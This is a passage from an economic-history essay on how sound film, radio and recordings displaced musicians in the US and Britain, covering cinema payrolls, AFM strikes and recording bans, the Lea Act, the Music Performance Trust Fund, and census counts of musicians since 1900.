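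But there were hardly any new jobs. Washington's white cinemas employed 103 people in their projection booths before sound (69 operators and 34 assistants) and 107 operators afterward. The money went to people who already worked there. More than a third of the 107 also had regular jobs elsewhere, 18 of them with the government.

The five big cinema chains told the Bureau that 13,000 converted theatres had taken on more operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians they had let go. The Bureau had no data to check this. The projectionists' union grew by only about 7,700, from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. Its president attributed the whole increase to sound, but if other cities were like Washington, many of the new members were promoted assistants. British cinemas also had to hire extra operators, but Izod (2019) concludes in *Arthur Dulay and John Grierson* that sound created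 fewer jobs there than it destroyed.

Few musicians could have become projectionists. The two unions had agreed to help each other in strikes but had no arrangement for moving dismissed musicians into operators' jobs. The projectionists' advantage also began to shrink almost at once. *Labor Troubles* recounts that their contracts started to expire in August 1930 and that, as equipment became easier to run, New York's operators accepted a 25% pay cut over two years.

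Radio was the only growing employer of musicians. One Washington station paid local players $3,895 in 1929, $8,133 in 1930, and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. In four weeks that April, it paid 81 musicians an average of $63 each, or less than $16 a week, so most of them must have treated it as a sideline. Even at $40 a week each, the 100 permanent jobs lost in white cinemas would have paid about $17,000 a month, nearly four times what this station was spending. Other stations hired players too, but the investigator found that some musicians already held more than one job, so it was unclear how much of the radio money reached musicians who were out of work.

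The AFM estimated in 1931 that 500 or 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio, not counting the stars. The larger growth in radio staff jobs came later. Weber estimated that about 250 players recorded all of Hollywood's music in 1930.

### The cinema owner's sums

Sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, according to Allegro's paraphrase of the historian Robin Kelley, and an orchestra of fifteen could cost close to $50,000 a year. An owner who replaced such an orchestra would therefore recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

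Few cinemas had an orchestra of fifteen, but the Washington figures give a rough estimate of what other owners saved. Each of the five first-class downtown cinemas dropped about ten players, whose union scale started at $75 a week, so it saved about $750 a week. It also had to pay about $100 a week more in the projection booth. The remaining $650 a week would have covered even the more expensive equipment in about 23 weeks.

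The result is quite different at the twelve smallest neighborhood cinemas, which had 14 musicians between them. If a pianist earned $40 a week, each cinema saved about $47 a week on average by dismissing its musicians. Replacing a $12 assistant with a second licensed operator and giving the first operator his raise cost about $33.50 a week. That left about $13 a week, so a $9,000 machine would take about thirteen years to pay for itself.

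Small cinemas probably bought sound equipment because audiences wanted talking pictures and the studios were making fewer silent ones. Owners had to install sound or lose customers, and pianists lost their jobs because the new films didn't need live music. The wage saving mattered little in these cinemas, so a pianist who offered to play for half pay could not have changed the decision much. This is a weakness in the venue model set out earlier, in which an owner weighs a player's wages against the price of a machine, because sound equipment also let owners show films that sold more tickets.

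Some owners did replace musicians with machines purely to save wages. Izod found in the trade press that thirty neighborhood cinemas in Chicago were still showing silent films in the summer of 1928, accompanied by an amplified record player. A "cue boy" changed the records to fit the scenes for $5 a week. Owners had often let their musicians go before they had sound films to show, to help pay for sound equipment. A few British cinemas hired musicians to change the records because they were better at timing the changes.

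### Strikes and the campaign against "canned music"

At first the union's locals went on strike. In 1927, musicians at a St. Louis cinema won seven weeks' full pay for sitting idle while sound films ran. Early the next year the same owners agreed to keep seven men, who received a week's pay for playing about ninety seconds at each show. Strikes followed in Des Moines, Omaha and elsewhere, and in Chicago 700 musicians picketed for three days. The disputes sometimes turned violent. A cinema in East St. Louis was bombed in February 1928, and three in Seattle were dynamited. By the end of 1929 even the St. Louis local, the most militant, had settled for a few face-saving concessions.

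In *President Weber's Annual Report*, Weber (1931) explained why the union had once been so strong. A theatre closed by a strike lost its takings for good, whereas a factory could make up lost output later. Sound films removed this threat because theatres could put on shows without musicians. Weber came to oppose strikes the union was certain to lose, and he thought organizers who promised victory were exploiting men who had lost their jobs.

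In the autumn of 1929 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) began a newspaper campaign to win over theatre audiences. Time reported that the first advertisement, a drawing of a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled, ran in some 600 papers. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League and used its advertisements to ask readers to sign and mail a coupon demanding "Living Music" in theatres. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces several of the union's advertisements. In one the robot feeds instruments into a meat grinder, and in another it is a nurse failing to soothe a baby. In a third the union complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres.

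The League spent over $500,000, which Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* converts to about $9 million in 2025 money. The money came from the 2% levy, so the musicians who still had theatre jobs were paying for it. Allegro puts the fund at $1.5 million by the end of 1928, which looks too early, because collecting that much at 2% of roughly $1 million a week would have taken about a year and a half.

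Some members did not want the campaign to win. The film studios hired from the Los Angeles local, and one of its officials, Edward W. Smith, predicted that talking pictures would "prove a boon to musicians", as they did for some of the local's members.

The public kept going to the cinema as recorded scores replaced live musicians. Weekly cinema attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro, and the general manager of the Fox studio reported that cinemas did 30% more business in 1929 than the year before. These figures show that any liking for live players was too weak to keep people away from sound films. Listeners may still have had a taste for live music, but they could not choose it without giving up the other attractions of a talking picture. Sound films also offered speech, songs and famous voices, and someone who missed the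 organist might still want to hear Al Jolson.

Signing the coupon did not commit anyone to paying for live music. To bring an orchestra back, enough customers would have had to stay away from cinemas without one, or pay more at cinemas that had one. A cable in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Tinned Music* (1929) reported that three large London cinemas re-engaged their bands in October 1929, which suggests some such demand. Other cinemas could not afford an orchestra because they were still paying for their sound equipment.

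The New York local tried again in 1936. It held a mass meeting of nearly 5,000 people, picketed cinemas across the city, and printed 50,000 buttons calling for the return of live music and stage acts. It then concentrated on RKO, a chain with 28 cinemas in the city. The campaign produced no lasting results. The AFM's 1937 convention turned down the local's proposals, which included direct action against the studios, and in July, to avoid bankruptcy, the local called off the campaign.

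### Britain

British musicians depended on cinemas even more than Americans did. In 1911 only 460 musicians in England and Wales said they worked in picture theatres. *Workers' Rights and Performing Rights* (Davison, 2012) reports that by 1928 cinemas provided at least 16,000 full-time jobs, between 75% and 80% of all paid musical work. At the Cinema House in Glasgow, which had about 1,300 seats, the musicians cost £97 a week in 1926, almost a quarter of the cinema's running costs. Cinema owners were keen to be rid of this expense, and *When Squawkies Became Talkies* (Izod, 2020), which draws on the Musicians' Union's records and a trade paper, finds that they wanted to dismiss their orchestras as soon as they could.

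Izod's *Screen Tests* compares the spread of sound in Scottish cinemas with the union's Glasgow branch's count of unemployed musicians in Scotland. In September 1929, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound and 70 musicians were out of work. A year later, only 27 cinemas were still without sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. Unemployment rose throughout Britain that year, but by far less than the roughly sevenfold increase among these musicians.

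For the whole country, Cloonan (2014), in *Musicians as Workers*, gives figures from the 1931 census, in which 7,458 male musicians and 2,013 female musicians were unemployed. That was 38% of the men and 32% of the women. The historian Cyril Ehrlich thought the census too low, and estimated that sound film had cost between 12,000 and 15,000 musicians their jobs by 1932. Measured against Davison's figures, this is somewhere between 56% and 75% of all paid musical work in Britain. A cable of September 1928, Australian and N.Z. Press Assn.'s *Talking Films*, had forecast that two-thirds of the country's musicians would lose their work within two years. The forecast was close, though it took longer. (The same cable expected 50,000 more dismissals in America, which is more than twice as many theatre players as the AFM had.)

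The government's figure was much smaller. In July 1931 a member of Parliament asked how many musicians were out of work and how far talking films were to blame. The Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, answered that 4,478 were registered as wholly unemployed at the state's labour exchanges on 22 June, according to Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates. She had no information on the cause and doubted she could find a comparable figure from before sound films.

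Her total from the official register in 1931 was less than half the census figure of 9,471 unemployed musicians. Part of the gap probably comes from the insurance rules. She had told the House earlier that the unemployment scheme covered musicians only if they were employees earning no more than £250 a year (Hansard, 1929). Better-paid and self-employed players had no benefit to claim and so less reason to register.

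The union shrank from just over 20,000 members in 1928 to 6,740 in 1936. Some of those who left may have kept playing and just stopped paying their subscriptions, so the decline is a poor measure of lost work. But it hurt the remaining players, because the union had to dismiss some of its organizers just as managers were using the large number of unemployed players to push wages down.

In Britain, as in Washington, many of the displaced musicians hoped to teach. Izod notes that ambitious pupils were now hard to find, because young players could see that experienced musicians had no work. American organists had gone through a similar change, but faster. When cinemas first spread, there were far too few organists, so people trained for the job until there were plenty. Then sound film arrived and left many of them with a skill that hardly any cinema wanted.

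## Union records of radio and recording work, and the jobs that bargaining kept

Some musicians who lost their cinema jobs hoped to work for the industries that had replaced them. Film studios, radio stations and record companies all needed players, and the AFM's figures show roughly how many jobs these industries created. The figures are harder to interpret because the union sometimes made employers hire players they didn't want. As a result, some live music survived for reasons that had little to do with listeners.

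### Jobs in the studios

Sound film created about 200 studio jobs that, according to Leiter, paid $500 a week, roughly ten times what the average theatre musician earned. Hundreds of players traveled to Los Angeles to try for them, and many had to borrow money to get home. By 1946 the eight major studios had agreed to employ a total of 339 players year-round, from 50 at each of the three largest studios to 36 at each of the four smallest. They also hired thousands of other people, including copyists and arrangers, for occasional work.

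In 1938 the Los Angeles local protected these jobs by stopping the studios from reusing one film's recorded music in another. The rule partly backfired, because it made a large stock of old soundtracks worthless and producers responded in part by using smaller orchestras.

Radio gave steady work to about seven times as many musicians as the major studios did. The table gives the AFM's figures for radio in 1949 and for theatres in 1950. Some people probably appear in more than one row.

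| Work | Players | Total pay | Average per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio staff, 1949 | 2,450 | $10.75 million | $4,390 |
| Single engagements on sponsored radio programs, 1949 | about 3,700 | $5.3 million | $1,440 |
| Theatres, all kinds of show, 1950 | 4,085 | $7.1 million | $1,730 |

Theatres employed about 22,000 musicians in 1926 and had lost nearly 18,000 of those jobs by 1950. Radio staff jobs and the major studios' yearly contracts together came to about 2,800, or about one steady new job for every six that theatres had lost. Radio paid musicians about $18 million in 1949, including single engagements on unsponsored programs. Theatres had been paying them at a rate of about $50 million a year in 1928–29, when a dollar bought more.

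Record companies hired musicians by the session and paid them well. In 1946 the union scale for three hours of recording was $41.25. A few years later, a musician who played a weekday evening in one of New York's larger hotels or catering halls earned $20 for four hours. Musicians who could get recording work earned almost three times as much per hour for it as they would have for playing in those hotels and halls.

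### Whom the union counted

The AFM's membership figures are a poor measure of how much work musicians had. Membership fell from 146,421 in 1928 to 101,111 in 1934, then rose to 242,167 by 1952. But by a 1947 estimate, only about 32,400 of some 216,000 members made their whole living from music. More than 86,000 had given up playing, either because they couldn't find work or because they had other interests. The New York local's entrance examination was a formality, and its dues of $24 a year included a $1,000 life insurance policy, so members who hardly ever played still had a reason to stay.

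The figures for jobs and pay are better, but they too came mostly from the union, which wanted the public to believe that machines were ruining its members. The historians who used these figures were not hostile to the union. The Chicago local sent its members complimentary copies of Leiter's book, although he criticized several of the union's policies. Brooks, reviewing Kraft's history, called it pro-labor and found a series of errors in its account of the early record industry, though he thought it stronger on the 1940s.

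Broadcasters, who opposed the union and had interests of their own, denied that records were putting musicians out of work, and a government panel that examined the issue during the Second World War agreed with them. The most trustworthy numbers are probably those written into contracts, such as the 339 film jobs, because employers signed the contracts too.

### Quotas at radio stations

Most radio stations in the 1930s employed no musicians. They played records or carried programs from a network whose orchestra was in another city. The AFM could not stop a station from playing a record it had bought, but it could threaten to stop its members from recording or playing for the networks.

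James Petrillo, head of the Chicago local, tried the first threat in February 1937 by barring its members from recording without permission. The ban lasted eighteen months and cost them a quarter of a million dollars in wages, according to Leiter. Time's *A.F.M.'s Ultimatum* gives half that figure, perhaps because it was published before the ban ended. Companies could still record elsewhere, but the ban pushed the national union to act.

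That summer the AFM threatened a national radio strike. After fourteen weeks of talks, the networks and their affiliated stations, which had been spending $3.5 million a year on staff musicians, agreed to spend another $2 million. In 1938 the independent stations agreed that each would spend 5.5% of its 1937 advertising sales above $15,000 on staff musicians, with the smallest stations exempt. A station with sales of $100,000 had to spend $4,675 a year, about enough for two players at $45 a week.

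The agreements lasted two years. The Department of Justice advised that they were illegal, and the parties let them expire in 1940. After that, the number of stations kept growing, but the number of staff musicians fell.

Petrillo, who became the AFM's president that year, then assigned each station a quota, set as a number of players instead of a sum of money. The union argued that affiliates were getting live music over the wire without paying the musicians who played it. If an affiliate refused its quota, the union first stopped famous bands from playing on the network that supplied it. Next it withdrew the network's own studio musicians from unsponsored programs, and finally it could call a strike. KSTP, an NBC affiliate in St. Paul, held out against a strike for eleven months in 1944 and 1945, then hired the players.

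Some of the jobs the union wanted did not involve playing music. Since 1927 it had represented the people in Chicago who put records on turntables, and in the 1940s the big broadcasting companies agreed to give this work to musicians across the country. Petrillo expected this to create at least 2,000 jobs, almost as many as the total number of staff musicians in radio in 1949. But at two of the networks, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees unions and employers, gave the work outside Chicago to the engineers' union. Jobs like these could have raised the count of employed musicians without any increase in live music.

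### The Lea Act

In July 1942 Petrillo made NBC cancel a series of concerts by an orchestra of 160 students at the National Music Camp in Interlochen, Michigan, and Congress lost patience with him over it. He argued that amateurs were using airtime that professionals could have filled, but NBC replaced the students with its own studio orchestra and hired no additional musicians.

The Lea Act of April 1946, known as the Anti-Petrillo Act, made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed or to pay for work that nobody did. It also protected noncommercial educational programs like Interlochen's. Offenders risked a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Petrillo tested it at once by calling a strike at WAAF, a Chicago station with three musicians, after it refused to hire three more. The government told the court that a switchboard operator and another woman in the office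 had been doing the strikers' work. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1947, though the trial judge later acquitted Petrillo for lack of proof.

The union stopped collecting fees from stations for musicians who only stood by, and in 1948 it stopped pressing the networks to make their affiliates hire. Leiter thought the main result of the law was that stations could now employ fewer live musicians or none. By 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 AM stations employed musicians steadily all year. This is some of the best evidence that many radio jobs had depended on union pressure rather than listeners' taste. But new stations were opening quickly and television had begun to compete for money, so the law doesn't explain every job lost after 1946.

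### The recording bans and the trust fund

On August 1, 1942, AFM members throughout the United States and Canada stopped making records. Petrillo said he had no objection to records that people played at home, which accounted for about 80% of sales. About 19% went to jukeboxes and 1% to radio stations, and these records replaced musicians. But record companies could not control how a record was used after they sold it, so the union's members stopped making records of any kind.

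The record companies had prepared for Petrillo's recording ban by building up a stock of unreleased recordings, and they also reissued old ones. Singers recorded with choirs instead of orchestras until Petrillo warned the best-known singers to stop. Some records used harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union's rules didn't cover, and others were made illicitly by bands with names such as Peter Piper. In any case, the war had cut off most of the shellac used to make records, so the companies could not have pressed many more.

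A Gallup poll in 1942 found 73% of the public in favor of legal action against Petrillo, and he turned down a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban. Decca still signed with the union in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in fourteen months later, when shellac was easier to get and Decca was recording the new songs. By then the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA and signed with Decca.

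The record companies agreed to pay a royalty into a fund that the union controlled, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 one. The fund hired musicians for free concerts in places such as veterans' hospitals and schools. It did not pay the players who had made the records, because they were already well paid. Between 1947 and 1950 the union spent about $4.5 million on nearly 19,000 performances. Leiter puts the number of single engagements at some 450,000, which comes to about $10 each.

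The fund did little for the musicians who had lost most. In the first round, the union gave each local $10.43 per member, whether or not those members had lost work to records, with a lower rate for members above a set number in the three biggest locals. A cinema organist put out of work counted the same as a plumber who played the trumpet at weekends. Some members complained that locals gave the engagements the fund paid for to favorites.

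The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a broader law on unions, required unions to share control of such funds with employers. When the recording contracts ran out at the end of that year, Petrillo began a second ban, which lasted until December 14, 1948. Under the settlement, an independent trustee took charge of a new Music Performance Trust Fund. The fund could hire nonunion musicians and could not charge admission.

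The fund still exists, and the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 4,728 performances and about $4.6 million in grants in the year to April 2025. Its income now depends on streaming revenue as well as sales of physical records, and three companies supply about 97% of what the record industry pays in. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2025) says it has distributed more than $630 million since 1948. That averages about $8 million a year, so its grants are now little more than half the average, even before adjusting for inflation. The fund's concerts are free to attend, so they provide no evidence of what people would pay to hear a live band.

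### Paying an orchestra not to play

Unions could also defend jobs one theatre at a time. The Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Gamble Enterprises, Inc.* (1953) concerned the Palace in Akron, Ohio, which had employed nine local musicians to accompany its stage acts. From about 1940 the Palace mostly showed films, with an occasional visit from a traveling band. AFM rules let a traveling band play such a show only if the union local consented or the theatre also employed a local orchestra. So whenever a band visited, the Palace paid its former musicians the union minimum, although they did not play.

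After the Taft-Hartley Act made it illegal for a union to exact pay "for services which are not performed", the Akron local asked for real work instead. Its players would perform overtures and intermission music, and play while the audience was leaving. The theatre did not want this music and refused, so the local withheld its consent and a traveling band canceled its show.

In March 1953 the Supreme Court ruled for the union, six to three. The majority held that the law banned payment for standing idle, but that a union could still ask an employer to pay for competent playing the employer didn't want. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought this left the ban with no effect except on "those without sufficient imagination to invent some 'work.'" The ruling did not require the Palace to hire anyone, and the court's record shows no lasting agreement between the two sides.

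Before 1947, the Palace didn't use the nine players it was already paying, even though they rehearsed there and were available if needed. A few tunes from them would have cost next to nothing extra. But the audience already had a traveling band to listen to, so this is evidence about demand for a second live band, not about demand for live music compared with records.

### Record limits in Britain and minimum orchestras on Broadway

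British law, unlike American law, let record companies control the broadcasting of their records. The companies and the Musicians' Union used this right to limit the hours of records that the BBC could play, an allowance called "needle time", which lasted until the late 1980s. To fill the other hours, the BBC kept its own orchestras and paid bands to perform songs in the studio that listeners could have heard on disc. In the 1940s, Canada's government banned records from the radio in the evening.

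American radio stations still do not have to pay performers when they broadcast a record. Hickey (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a bill that would require them to pay and a rival resolution that opposes any new royalty of this kind.

On Broadway, the union protected musicians' jobs by contract. In the early 1950s the New York local required at least 22 musicians for a musical in a theatre with more than 1,100 seats, and six for a play in which music was important. A producer who used only recorded music in a play still had to hire four. When the producer of *In Time to Come* refused to do so in 1942, the union picketed the theatre. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had tickets, would not cross the picket line, but she wrote in her newspaper column that the demand surprised her.

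Broadway's minimum orchestra sizes had risen to between 24 and 26 players in the largest theatres by March 2003, when producers tried to eliminate them. The musicians struck for four days. The producers had prepared computerized accompaniment, but actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket lines, and eighteen musicals shut down. The settlement kept the minimums but cut them to 18 or 19 players in the largest theatres.

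The contract did not account for every job in a Broadway pit. Under one rule in Leiter's day, a producer who opened a musical with more than the minimum number of players could not reduce the orchestra for six weeks. The union would hardly have needed that rule unless some producers chose to hire extra players.

### How much of the survival did bargaining cause?

Rules like these can keep live music going even if nobody in the audience cares for it. In the invented town described earlier, only 100 of 1,000 restaurants kept a trio once a $60 machine was available. If the union then made every restaurant with a machine pay a trio's $600 a week anyway, the machine would save owners nothing. The number of restaurants with trios would rise back to 700, the number before the machine arrived, without any change in diners' tastes.

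Subsidies also kept musicians in work. The Works Progress Administration, a federal relief agency, employed 12,300 AFM members at its peak in the second half of the 1930s, about three times as many as worked in theatres in 1934. Because the government was paying them, their number is little evidence of what audiences would have spent. Economists who use the survival of live music as evidence of a preference for human performers need to exclude such work, or at least find out how much of it would have continued without support.

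I think most of today's live music doesn't depend on union protection. No quota forces a bar to hire a guitarist or a couple to book a wedding band, and nobody has to buy a concert ticket. The trust fund pays for about thirteen performances a day across the United States and Canada, which can't account for much of the total. The jobs that depended most on union pressure, such as staff positions at small radio stations, disappeared when the pressure stopped.

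Union protection once covered more everyday work than it does now. In the early 1950s, every major ballroom in New York had to hire a minimum number of musicians whenever it used any music, and the catering halls that held weddings paid union rates. A band at a New York hotel wedding in 1953 is therefore weaker evidence of what the hosts liked than a wedding band is today.

A federal tax also worked against musicians by adding 20% to customers' bills in places with live entertainment. Owners could avoid the tax by replacing the band with a jukebox, and Leiter reports that some did. Those places probably had less live music than customers would have paid for without the tax.

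## Census counts of musicians since 1900

The US census is a better source for long-run trends than the union's membership because it recorded occupations nationwide every ten years. In his EIG essay, Ozimek used a long-run count of this kind to put the number of people employed as musicians or composers above 200,000, "more than at any time back to 1850". A reader replied that the population had grown much faster, leaving about half as many musicians per person as in 1900. Both claims depend on who counts as a musician, and the Census Bureau has changed that definition several times.

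### The counts

| Year | Who is counted | Number | Population (millions) | Labor force (millions) | Per 100,000 people | Per 100,000 in labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Musicians and music teachers | 92,000 | 76.2 | 29.0 | 121 | 317 |
| 1910 | Same | 139,000 | 92.2 | 37.3 | 151 | 373 |
| 1920 | Same | 130,000 | 106.0 | 42.2 | 123 | 308 |
| 1930 | Same | 165,000 | 123.2 | 48.7 | 134 | 339 |
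| 1940 | Same | 167,000 | 132.2 | 51.7 | 126 | 323 |
| 1950 | Same | 166,000 | 151.3 | 59.0 | 110 | 281 |
| 1960 | Same | 198,000 | 179.3 | 68.0 | 110 | 291 |
| 1970 | Musicians and composers | 99,000 | 203.2 | 79.8 | 49 | 124 |
| 1980 | Same | 140,000 | 226.5 | 104.4 | 62 | 134 |
| 1990 | Same | 148,000 | 248.7 | 123 | 60 | 120 |
| 2017 | Musicians, singers and related workers | 142,000 | 325 | 160 | 44 | 89 |
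| 2018 | Musicians and singers | 107,000 | 327 | 162 | 33 | 66 |
| 2024 | Same | 106,000 | 340 | 168 | 31 | 63 |
| 2025 | *Jobs* as musicians and singers | 170,400 | 342 | 170.3 (jobs) | 50 | 100 |
| 2025 | *Jobs* as musicians, singers, music directors and composers | 221,500 | 342 | 170.3 (jobs) | 65 | 130 |

In 1900 there were 92,000 musicians and music teachers among 76.2 million people, or about 121 per 100,000. In 2024 there were about 106,000 musicians and singers among 340 million people, or about 31 per 100,000.

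The figures up to 1960 come from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. *Trends in Artist Occupations* (Ellis and Beresford, 1994), a study for the National Endowment for the Arts, gives the 1990 count and the growth rates used to calculate the 1970 and 1980 figures. After 2000 the Census Bureau moved its question about occupation to a yearly sample survey, the American Community Survey. The 2018 and 2024 figures come from that survey, as republished in Data USA's *Musicians and singers*. The table has no figures from 1991 to 2017, so it would miss a peak in those years.

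### Who counted as a musician

Through 1960, the census counted players and music teachers under a single heading, and teachers must have made up a large part of it. The AFM had organized most of the trade by 1913, yet its 64,000 members were less than half of the 139,000 people counted in 1910. The count fell from 198,000 in 1960 to 99,000 in 1970, when the heading no longer included teachers. Unless tens of thousands of players gave up music in the 1960s, about half of the people counted in 1960 were teachers.

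Before 1940, the census counted "gainful workers", people who usually worked for pay, whether or not they had a job at the time. From 1940 it counted the labor force, people who were working or looking for work in a particular week. The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* recalculated the older figures to fit the 1940 list of occupations, which raised the number of musicians by only 1%. It did not correct for the change in who was counted, so an elderly violinist who had stopped looking for engagements might be counted as a musician in 1930 but not in 1940.

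The census category for musicians added composers in 1970. In 2018 the survey narrowed its category again by moving music directors and composers into a separate one. The count fell in a single year from 142,207, according to Data USA's *Musicians, singers, & related workers*, to 106,938, but the actual number of musicians did not fall by a quarter.

All these counts record only one occupation per person, the one they worked the most hours in, so a nurse who sings at weddings every Saturday is counted as a nurse. This matters more for music than for most trades, since more than half of the members of the American Federation of Musicians had a second occupation in 1913.

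Unlike counts of people by their main work, counts of jobs include a nurse who also works as a musician. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* lists 169,800 jobs in the occupation in 2024, about 64,000 more than the number of people who had it as their main work. The extra jobs must belong mostly to people like the nurse or to players with more than one employer.

The government's survey of employers found only 36,180 musicians and singers on payrolls in May 2025, far below the number of people who work as musicians, according to *Musicians and Singers Pay* (2026) from Wagedex, a website that republishes official pay data. Wagedex attributes the gap to the self-employed, whom the survey leaves out, but they explain only part of it. Slightly under half of the 170,400 jobs in the wider count are self-employment, which leaves about 90,000 employees, 54,000 more than the survey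 found. Most of those 54,000 probably work for churches. The survey found 7,640 musicians in religious organizations, while Data USA reports that 43% of all musicians and singers, or about 46,000 people, work for them.

Two government surveys of people can give very different counts of musicians. The 1970 census found 96,500 musicians and composers, before the Census Bureau reclassified the answers to match later years. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Employment and Unemployment of Artists* (1976) reports 126,000 in 1971 and 151,000 in 1975, based on a smaller monthly survey. Combining the two sources would make the profession appear to have grown by 30% in a year.

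### Are there more musicians than ever?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Music Directors and Composers* lists 51,100 jobs in 2025. Adding the 170,400 for musicians and singers brings the total to 221,500, which is above 200,000 and 12% above the 198,000 musicians and music teachers of 1960, the largest earlier figure in the table. Ozimek's statement therefore holds for the number of jobs.

But Ozimek wrote of "individuals", not jobs. A footnote in his essay explains that waiters held 2.3 million jobs in 2024 although only 1.9 million people worked as waiters, because many had more than one job. Waiters had about a fifth more jobs than people, while musicians and singers had 60% more.

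Well under 200,000 people mainly make music for a living. Even if each of the 51,100 jobs for music directors and composers is somebody's main work, adding them to the 106,000 musicians and singers gives about 157,000 people, fewer than in any census from 1930 to 1960.

Ozimek's chart may count music teachers along with players, as the old census heading did. Such a count might pass 200,000 people today. The reader who objected saw a rise of two and a half times on the chart since 1900. If today's figure is a little over 200,000, the 1900 figure would be somewhere above 80,000, close to the census count that included teachers. The record would then be for players and teachers combined, which is weaker evidence about live performance.

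There may still be more performers today than in 1900 or 1930. If half the people in the 1930 count were teachers, about 82,000 were performers, compared with 106,000 people who now work mainly as musicians and singers. The published headings don't show how many were teachers, so this comparison is uncertain. The population has also nearly tripled since 1930, so even an exact count of performers would be little help in estimating how much live music each person pays for.

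### Has the number per person halved?

Today's 221,500 jobs are 2.4 times the 92,000 musicians and music teachers counted in 1900, but the population is about 4.5 times as large. The number per 100,000 people therefore fell from 121 to 65, or by 46%. As a share of the labor force, which has grown faster than the population, it fell by 59%.

But the objection has the same fault as the claim, because the 1900 figure includes teachers and the 2025 figure doesn't. At today's rate of 65 per 100,000, the 1900 population would have included about 49,000 musicians and composers. If more than 43,000 of the 92,000 people in the 1900 count were teachers, the rate for everyone else has not fallen. Judging by the union's membership and the 1970 figures, that is quite possible. The 2025 figure also includes second jobs, which the 1900 count left out.

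Counts of people by their main work avoid the problem of second jobs, and the AFM's records give a rough starting point. In 1913, fewer than 32,000 members made their living from music alone, or about 33 for every 100,000 Americans. The rate for musicians and singers in 2024 was 31. Adding the organists, singers, soloists and nonunion players of 1913 would raise the 1913 figure, perhaps by a lot, so the share of Americans who live mainly by performing has probably fallen, though these sources don't establish that it has halved.

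Comparisons are more reliable between years that used the same occupational heading. Musicians and music teachers fell from 151 per 100,000 people in 1910 to 110 in 1960, a drop of 27%. Musicians and composers, counted without music teachers, rose from 49 per 100,000 in 1970 to 62 in 1980, then slipped to 60 in 1990. In 2017, under a heading that covered nearly the same occupations as in 1990, the rate was 44. That is 29% below 1980, although part of the difference may come from the change of survey.

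The number of musicians has grown over the century, but their share of the population has fallen for most of it. The main exception was the 1970s. Ozimek also expects people to buy more of the human touch as they get richer. Americans were far richer in 2017 than in 1980, yet a smaller share of them worked mainly as musicians.

### Jobs now and the official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 169,800 jobs for musicians and singers in 2024, 47% of them self-employment. An earlier edition of its *Musicians and Singers* listed 187,600 for 2018, 38% of them self-employment. The total fell by about a tenth in six years. Jobs with an employer fell from about 116,000 to 90,000, while self-employment rose from about 71,000 to 80,000. The pandemic closed concert halls and churches during this period, so it is hard to tell a lasting change from a slow recovery.

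Employment of musicians and singers is projected to grow by 0.3%, or about 600 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, according to the newest projection, published in August 2026. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a federal guide to occupations, lists this as "little or no change", with 17,400 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave. The previous edition projected 1% growth. Its forecasters expected interest in live music to support demand, and smaller classical audiences and less churchgoing to reduce it. In the newest projection, music directors and composers gain 600 jobs, or 1%, and total employment grows by 3.5%, so musicians would again become a smaller share of the workforce.

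Forecasts of this kind have missed before. The 2018 edition projected 300 more jobs by 2028, and by 2024 there were 17,800 fewer.

The forecasters also assume that technology will advance at about its past pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves much faster, and that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media. The projection for musicians is therefore not evidence of what would happen to them after advanced AI.

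### The turning points and the machines

The census figures for musicians fell only occasionally as new music machines spread, which suggests that machines alone did not determine the number of musicians. Between 1900 and 1910, while families were buying phonographs and player pianos, the number of musicians and music teachers rose by half, and the rate reached its highest point in the table.

The number of musicians and music teachers per person fell by 19% in the 1910s, the steepest fall in any decade up to 1960. Regular radio broadcasting had not begun, sound film was years away, and cinemas were hiring musicians. Sousa had predicted that home machines would take pupils away from music teachers, and the fall could be a sign that he was right. The census dates may also have contributed, because the 1910 census described the country in mid-April and the 1920 census described it on January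 1, when summer gardens and resorts had no work for players.

The census count of musicians rose by 27% in the 1920s, as cinemas hired more players. It then hardly changed between 1930 and 1940, although sound film, the jukebox and the Depression all hit musicians at about that time. This is surprising because, by the union's figures, theatres lost half their players in two years.

The census missed much of the loss of theatre jobs for several reasons. By the 1930 count, taken on April 1, thousands of cinema musicians had already lost their jobs, but an organist dismissed the winter before could still give her occupation as organist. The 1940 count included people who were looking for work or had places in government relief orchestras. The loss of roughly 10,000 theatre jobs was a disaster for one branch of the trade, but it equalled only 6% of the 165,000 musicians and teachers counted in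 1930, half of whom were teachers.

The number of musicians per person fell by 13% in the 1940s, when jukeboxes were well established and radio stations were filling more of their hours with records. In the 1950s, as television spread to most American homes, the count rose by 22%, slightly faster than the population. That figure uses the Census Bureau's 1960 definitions, which put the 1950 count at 162,000. The count includes teachers, and families with growing numbers of children may have hired more piano teachers, which would hide a fall among players. In the 1970s, when disc jockeys were replacing the bands at Rushton's high school, the number of musicians and composers rose by 41%.

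These dates can't show what caused any of the changes. A census every ten years can't separate Prohibition from radio, or sound film from the Depression, because each pair falls largely between the same two counts. The national total also has no comparison group like Washington's stage-show cinemas, because radio reached nearly everyone in the country within a few years. Recordings could have slowed the growth in the number of musicians without the table showing it.

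### What a steady count can hide

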